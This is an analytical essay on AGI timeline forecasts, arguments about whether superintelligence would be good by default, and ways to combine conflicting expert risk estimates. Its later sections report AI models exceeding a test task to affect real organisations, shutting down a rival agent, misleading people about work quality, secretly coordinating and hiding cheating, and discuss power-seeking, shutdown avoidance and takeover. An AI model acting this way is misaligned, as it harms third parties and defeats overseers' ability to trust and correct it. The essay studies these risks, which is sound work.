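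Adamczewski found two weaknesses in this procedure. The minor one is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through three points, and the misfit is sometimes large. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

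Averaging the answers matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of arrival by some year at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The average is 20%, although four of the five gave 5% or less. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. Answers to the question about jobs were split in a similar way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near 0% and another with probabilities near 100%, so an average of about 50% matches hardly anyone's view.

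Adamczewski's preferred summary pools experts' answers about tasks and jobs and takes the median. It gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and recommends above all that people stop quoting a single year and show how much experts disagree. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

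Ana's estimate of a 5% chance of human-level AI within 30 years would not have been unusual among these respondents. Ben and Chen's estimate of 90% would have been high but not rare, since about one in seven of the people who gave a probability of HLMI within 40 years said 95% or more.

### A panel that answered in 2026

Much more recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose earlier forecasts were unusually accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

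The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is easier to meet than HLMI in some respects, because it excludes physical work, requires the system to do only 90% of the tasks, and allows it to cost more than a person. But the system must be on sale, so one that a laboratory used only internally would not count.

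Panellists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly, by giving the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but a year of 2047. A critic had already objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), that the institute reported answers about how panellists would vote as if they were probabilities of the events themselves.

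It is easy to misread the year 2050 as meaning a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so a planner has to multiply:

P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median year. Over the 30 years that matter to Ana, Ben and Chen, ending in 2056, the chance is a little under 50%, far from both Ana's 5% and Ben and Chen's 90%.

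The panel expected much faster progress on software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The median expert also forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A person can consistently expect eight-hour programming tasks by 2030 and AGI by 2050 only if they believe that a great deal of professional work is much harder to automate than programming.

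### Forecasting sites and small teams

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, and its combined estimate changes as people revise them. Grace and colleagues report that its median year for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By early 2026 it had risen to 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Despite this recent rise, TechBullion describes the change since 2020 as an accelerating collapse. The article also gives the wrong date for the 2023 survey of researchers, but ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) also reports 2033 for Metaculus.

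The Metaculus question and the panel's describe slightly different things. For Metaculus, a system must, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model car from instructions. It does not have to outperform the best professionals in every office job, which may partly explain the earlier date.

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong competitive record, published an estimate in January 2026 based on the views of eight members. According to ABC Money, the team gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. The 2041 date is close to the researchers' latest date for HLMI and eight years later than the Metaculus date.

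The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every quarter. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the project's April 2026 update with other predictions. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's leaders, expected an "automated coder" in 2028, meaning a system able to take over the programming at an AI company. Such a system would fall well short of human-level AI, because people would still have to decide what to build and do the jobs outside software. It could still matter a great deal if automated programming speeds up AI research.

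Lee's main complaint is about a bolder forecast, "AGI 2027", which ends the *State of AI Report 2026*'s predictions for the next 12 months. The investor Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital published the report in October. He grades each year's predictions the following autumn, but the report does not define AGI, so nobody can say what would make this one correct.

Forecasts from explicit models vary more than any of these. Grace and colleagues list several from a 2023 review. One, which estimates the necessary computing power by comparison with the brain, had a median of 2052. Others gave dates after 2100, in one case after 3000. Sarma and colleagues found that more recent models based on computing power centre on the 2030s.

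### What laboratory leaders say

The people who run AI companies generally expect AGI sooner than the researchers and panellists do. TechBullion reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI was likely within a few years and possible by 2027. Elon Musk, who had once predicted it for 2025, expected it by the end of 2026 if xAI could build enough infrastructure. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

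Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast closer to the others. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. By October he expected it in two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a demanding standard.

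Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower standard for AGI. His "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, without matching the most gifted. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

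### The view that AGI is already here

Some researchers think human-level AI already exists. In *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that present language models have general intelligence. Their argument is mainly about the standard, which they think should require only breadth and reasonable competence. People count as generally intelligent even though no one is good at everything, so they think it would be unfair to demand that a machine match the best experts in every field.

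Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it within three to five. Only 3.9% said that nobody could ever achieve it.

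About 52% of respondents thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, yet about two-thirds thought it already existed or would exist within five years. The sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

For a research planner, whether to call present systems AGI is mostly a question of vocabulary. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about the word, their argument doesn't establish when machines will be able to replace an engineer or run a laboratory without supervision, which are the abilities safety researchers need to plan for. The argument does create a practical problem for anyone who funds work "in case AGI arrives", because two members of the same grants committee could now disagree about whether it has.

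### Who answers, and what they have to gain

The large surveys reach people who publish at academic conferences. Leading AI companies have published less there in recent years, so their staff are probably under-represented, as Portfolio notes. If staff share their leaders' expectations, a sample with more of these employees would give earlier dates. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

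The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and people with strong views about advanced AI may be more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace defends the method partly by arguing that the invitations are too vague about the subject to attract people with a particular interest in it. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates, though authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invited authors in general. These checks cannot show how people who did not reply would have answered.

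Knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone good at predicting dates decades ahead, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Superforecasters are better at forecasting but know less about AI, so it is mildly reassuring that their forecast on LEAP's question was within three years of the experts'. Accuracy on short-range questions may not help much in judging long-range forecasts, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with short and long timelines did about equally well.

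Leaders of AI laboratories have an interest in predicting that AGI will come soon, because a company that seems close to it can raise money and hire people more easily. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, suspected that some of the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's newly released Astra model might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Planners should not put much weight on such a remark made during a product launch.

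People at AI laboratories have an interest in claiming that AGI is near, but that does not make the claim false, and they have evidence that others lack. They see models before release and know how much of their own research AI already does. Academics have interests too, since someone who has spent a career on an alternative to language models has a reason to hope that language models will stall. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so part of the agreement inside the laboratories existed before anyone there had seen an unreleased model. This selection effect is hard to remove.

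A change in one person's forecast is easier to interpret than the forecast itself. Hassabis had much the same job and commercial interests in January 2026 as in October, so those interests do not readily explain why his expected date moved closer. The researchers' HLMI date also moved closer between 2022 and 2024. This is informative for a similar reason, since the question stayed the same and the respondents came from much the same pool.

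## Would superintelligence be good by default?

Research planners need to estimate both how likely human-level AI is to arrive by a given date and how likely it is to cause disaster if it does. Some people put the chance of disaster at zero. They may believe that a far more intelligent mind would also be morally better, that companies will only build what serves people, or that the benefits will be large enough to outweigh any harm.

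### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning of an AI takeover, recalls believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would know what that was better than people do. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning behind such a view in *The Singularity* (2010), without endorsing it. If Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is also fully moral, and if more intelligent systems are more rational, then an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion".

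One argument that superintelligence would be good by default needs three premises: that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them, and that it will then act on them. The last is the weakest, since a good con artist understands what the victim will suffer and uses that knowledge to choose the victim. Elon Musk suggested another argument in 2023 that doesn't depend on moral truths. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. But interest doesn't guarantee good treatment, since biologists find fruit flies interesting and still kill them in experiments.

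Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent has for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine might then care only about calculating the digits of pi. It could know every moral truth and still not care, if David Hume was right that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire. Kantians reject Hume's view and would call such a machine irrational. Bostrom can accept that description, because the machine would be just as good at planning, and that skill is what makes it dangerous.

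*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, 2021) objects that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine will surpass people at everything relies on general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, while the claim that it will pursue a pointless goal forever relies on the narrower skill of finding means to ends. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (by the mathematician Olle Häggström, 2021) replies that a machine can reflect on its goal without giving it up. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips may study ethics thoroughly and ask whether it ought to have a different goal, but keep the one it has because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

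Häggström's reply works if a machine judges its goals by the goals it already has. People do not always do that, and nobody knows whether an advanced AI system would, so a morally wise superintelligence remains possible but not assured. The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which might make humanlike values more likely than a goal such as calculating digits of pi.

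### Would it seek power?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to doubt that a machine with a strange goal would pursue it quietly enough to be harmless. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from calculating any.

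Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A much simplified case conveys the idea. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state of the world, or stay on and steer towards any one of *n* other states. If nobody knows its goal, and each of the *n* + 1 states is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, then

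P(it prefers to stay on) = n / (n + 1)

With nine states to choose from, the probability is 90%. Staying on leaves more states open, and the one the machine most prefers is probably among them. This is true even if the machine doesn't value survival or dislike people.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis under more general assumptions in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), including choices with uncertain results. He too assumed that an agent's desires are random, and found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these leanings support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the thesis has some truth but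 limited use for prediction, since it is often impossible to rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He adds that the thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a superintelligence might be.

Assuming random goals is unrealistic because developers train their systems. Training could produce goals that give a system little reason to seek power, such as finishing a task and stopping. It could also produce a desire for high scores, which would give the system a reason to take control of the scoring. Planners cannot tell from the philosophical arguments which of these will happen, so they have to look at how real systems behave.

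### Will makers and markets prevent harm?

The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Bostrom that being smart is different from wanting something in particular. But he dismisses the danger in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) because he finds it absurd that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is a machine that people build, own and control, and that it is no more likely than a toaster to develop its own goals. Yann LeCun has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by gradual improvement.

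Firms have a strong reason not to kill their customers, but the market guarantees safety only if faults show up in testing or soon after sale, the people harmed are customers or have some other hold over the maker, and someone can withdraw the product. Jet engines meet these conditions fairly well. Leaded petrol did not, because much of the harm fell on people who had not bought it, and companies sold it for decades. A superintelligence might meet none of the conditions, particularly if it behaved well only during testing.

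Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues more modestly that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He calls this a "race to the top" in a reply to a critic, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). One of his examples is that Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while it strengthened their safeguards against misuse for hacking. He thinks the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result. The example shows that a company will sometimes give up a competitive advantage for safety. But it also counts against the optimists' theory, which predicts that the market will reward caution.

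Competition can also lead a company to act against its own leader's advice. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated from about 11 weeks of internal data that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", as Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) notes.

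### Could the benefits outweigh any harm?

Andreessen also argues from AI's benefits. He expects AI to give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a capable assistant. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he likens preventing life-saving AI to murder. His premises are that AI will bring enormous gains in health, wealth and knowledge, and that its harms will be small or easy to repair.

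If the harms include human extinction, the second premise is false, and nobody would be left to enjoy the gains. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks we should prepare for and welcome the succession of humanity by AI, so he could consider a future good even if most people would call it a catastrophe. A planner should ask someone with Sutton's view what they mean by "good" before asking how likely a good outcome is.

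A gamble can have a positive expected value even when one possible result is terrible. Suppose somebody values a good result at +100 and a disaster at −1,000, and gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. The expected value is 95 − 50 = 45, so this person should want the technology. If research cut the chance of disaster to 2.5%, the expected value would rise to 97.5 − 25 = 72.5. Similarly, the benefits of a bridge may outweigh the deaths of workers who fall while building it, but a safety net is still worthwhile. Delay has downsides too, but much safety research doesn't require it.

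### "Probably good" and "guaranteed good"

Ben thinks superintelligence will probably be good, but the 2% chance he gives to a bad outcome is still a reason to ask whether safety research is worth funding. Someone who thinks a good outcome is guaranteed has no reason to fund safety research, and would see useful work only in making the technology arrive sooner or spreading its benefits more widely.

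Some arguments that superintelligence is guaranteed to be good still imply that safety research is needed. Pinker and LeCun expect a good result because engineers will test and improve their systems. Testing and improving AI systems for safety is safety research, so their optimism depends on someone doing it. They could consistently say that companies rather than charities should pay for it, but not that nobody needs to.

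If greater intelligence brings moral insight, models should behave better as they become more capable, even without extra safety training. Researchers can test this prediction, and such a test would be useful to a funder who is unsure about Bostrom's thesis.

A guarantee that superintelligence would be good would also have to cover misuse, because a machine that does exactly what its user wants could help a terrorist. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, told the Harvard Gazette that a large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and which is hard to safeguard. He thinks developers can make a closed model very secure against misuse if they use every available safeguard.

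### The view that institutions will decide

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see AI as a transformative technology with broad potential benefits, but expect the pace of social change to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They are neither confident of a good result nor fearful of a bad one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that both utopians and pessimists wrongly treat AI as something like a separate species.

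The 2026 article charts views by how seriously people take the power of AI and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and neglect the bottlenecks, and some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down, do the same. Defenders of the status quo do the opposite and treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously.

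Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that the real constraint is clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. On this view, the benefits of superintelligence are no more guaranteed than the dangers.

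For research planning, they mainly recommend a broad set of defences in which alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, is only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. One reason they give is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making one company's model safe will not be enough. Casper and his co-authors similarly conclude that companies' and governments' current choices will largely determine what happens.

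Resilience against cyberattacks, fraud and unemployment is worth building whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. It is less clear that resilience would help against a system able to defeat the institutions themselves. A hospital can keep paper records in case its computers fail, but there is no similar precaution against an opponent that plans better than every government. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that such a system is not close. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because their view depends heavily on the results.

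### What experts expect

Most AI researchers are optimistic, but few think a good outcome is guaranteed. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight percent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

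The question assumes that HLMI arrives, so the answers estimate roughly the same conditional probability as the figures for Ana, Ben and Chen. The median respondent gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and the mean was 9%. Ben's 2% is on the optimistic side, while Ana and Chen's 30% is well above average. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there.

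Respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow immediately after HLMI. They gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. Some of the optimism may therefore come from respondents who were picturing roughly human-level AI rather than superintelligence.

Wording affected the answers on extinction, as it had the answers on dates. In one group, 47% put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%. In another group, asked only about cases where this happens because people cannot control AI, 51% put the chance above 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The gap is small enough to be random variation, but it is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as precise.

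Seven in ten of the researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. A majority also thought that machines doing what people ask for, rather than what people want, is at least a very important problem. But the researchers did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that advanced systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

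Forecasters outside AI research have tended to think extinction from AI is less likely than AI experts do. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues found that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers newer evidence. In its eighth wave, 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public forecast that AI would have a somewhat or very positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures are weak evidence about superintelligence, because many of the experts were probably thinking of much weaker systems. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050, after the 20-year period ends.

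In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave one estimate assuming slow progress up to 2030, with AI only a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both intellectual and physical work.

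| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% figure better indicates what experts expect if very powerful AI arrives, although it applies to an arrival so soon that people would have little time to prepare. The 2% figure should not reassure anyone who thinks superintelligence would be safe, because even if progress is slow until 2030, superintelligence could still appear in the following 70 years.

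Forecasters considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The median expert also gave a roughly one-in-four chance that, if progress is rapid, two more of the world's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute chose AI's benefits as the subject of the next wave and expected those forecasts to be an interesting counterpoint.

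### How present systems behave

Unlike opinion surveys, tests can show whether training gives AI systems the goals that people intend, though only for systems that already exist. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

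In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes some of the behaviour behind the change. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent when several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. It also misled people about the quality of its work. Instrumental convergence predicts behaviour like shutting down a competitor, but the experimenters set up the competition, so the result does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

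METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the company removed nothing.

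This is poor evidence that superintelligence would be good by default. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their safety will not carry over to a superintelligence. The reassurance may also not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

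Sceptics read the same incidents differently. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents broke their instructions, communicated secretly and covered up their cheating. The article's two authors, who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They expect the risks to resemble familiar ones and to have familiar remedies. But they also say that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, so their argument does not support a guarantee of a good outcome. A planner does not need to settle whether the agents had a will of their own, because the victims of the attack would have needed the same protection either way.

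Paul Christiano thinks the Hugging Face case was close to a rehearsal for something much worse. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the text of three lectures from November in which he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and no person or government can stop them.

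Christiano argues that because developers reward models for high scores, training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He also argues that the agents in the Hugging Face case followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control.

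The second part of the argument is that AI is advancing quickly. Christiano says AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and he expects something similar in AI research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. None of the available remedies is dependable yet. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says that training on human feedback will probably break down at some point, and he puts the chance that his own research centre's alternative will succeed closer to 10% than to 50%.

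The claim about training has the best evidence, since several companies' systems have now cheated in the way Christiano describes. The step from cheating on a test to seizing control of a country is much more speculative, and he says he has no quantitative model for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the predictions with the shortest timelines an outlier, and reports that most people who worry about extreme risks still think those risks are a few years away. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR and shares much of Christiano's concern, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, it is hard either to confirm his warning or to show that the risk is small.

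In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November, he said that the chance of a takeover would be about that of a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but that he hoped it would be much lower because they would not. The 15% accounts for the chance that sufficiently powerful AI does not arrive in time, so it corresponds to the product of the planner's two probabilities. The coin flip estimate is conditional on both arrival and reckless development. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 5% that the median researcher gave in 2023, which assumed that HLMI would arrive eventually and left open how carefully people would build it.

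## How should conflicting views be turned into a probability?

Ana, Ben and Chen put the chance of disaster at 1.5%, 1.8% and 27%, but a funder who consults them needs a single figure to work out whether research on the danger is worth its cost. The funder could use a favourite expert's figure. Whether that is reasonable depends on how people should respond when others who know just as much disagree with them, and philosophers are divided about this.

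### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who are peers dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each friend should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own, because at least one of them has made a mistake and nothing apart from the disputed arithmetic indicates which one.

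Adam Elga defends a similar rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), that people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. Someone who favoured their own answer in every dispute with a peer would think they had probably been right each time. After a hundred disputes, they would conclude that they were the better judge without having checked any of the answers, which Elga finds absurd.

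Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that giving both opinions equal weight discards the evidence both people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person says 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. Under equal weight both move to 50%, however clearly the evidence pointed to 20%. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but he thinks the person who judged well may stay closer to their original view. This is hard to follow as advice, because the person who misread the evidence also feels sure they read it well.

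Elga's rule is also limited to cases where people consider each other equally reliable on the subject to begin with. Two people who disagree about abortion usually don't, because they also disagree about many connected moral questions. The same goes for a researcher who thinks language models can never plan and one who thinks they already do, because they probably also disagree about what tests measure and which recent results matter.

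A funder outside the dispute has no such reason to favour either researcher, so equal weight is a sensible starting point. Good reasons to depart from it, such as an arithmetical slip, an unusual definition of AGI, or a poor forecasting record, do not assume an answer to the dispute. Christensen likewise allows one friend to ignore the other's answer if it puts their share at $450, more than the whole bill.

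### Shared evidence and copied opinions

Averaging can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose two engineers each start with a 50% credence that a bridge is sound, run separate tests, and each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the tests are independent, someone who learns both results should multiply the odds, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. If both engineers read the same test report, the combined probability is still 80%, because the second opinion is only a check on whether the first engineer read the report properly.

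The number of experts who agree therefore matters less than the number of separate sources behind them. Suppose *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. Their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

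In November 2026, many forecasters changed their minds because of one report. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly a system that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described many other people revising their dates after the same report.

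A planner who treated each of these revisions as separate evidence would count METR's estimate many times. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and if its estimate is wrong, all of these forecasts are wrong too.

An expert who shifts towards colleagues' views before answering makes the group look more united without adding information. A planner who then averages the answers counts the popular view twice. The planner can avoid this by asking each expert for an estimate and reasons before they hear anyone else's, and then letting the experts exchange evidence.

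### Three ways to combine the estimates

The simplest way to combine the three estimates is the plain average:

(1.5% + 1.8% + 27%) / 3 = 10.1%

Another method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Ana's odds of disaster are 0.0152, Ben's are 0.0183 and Chen's are 0.3699. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

(0.0152 × 0.0183 × 0.3699)^(1/3) ≈ 0.047

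Odds of 0.047 correspond to a probability of 0.047 / 1.047, or 4.5%.

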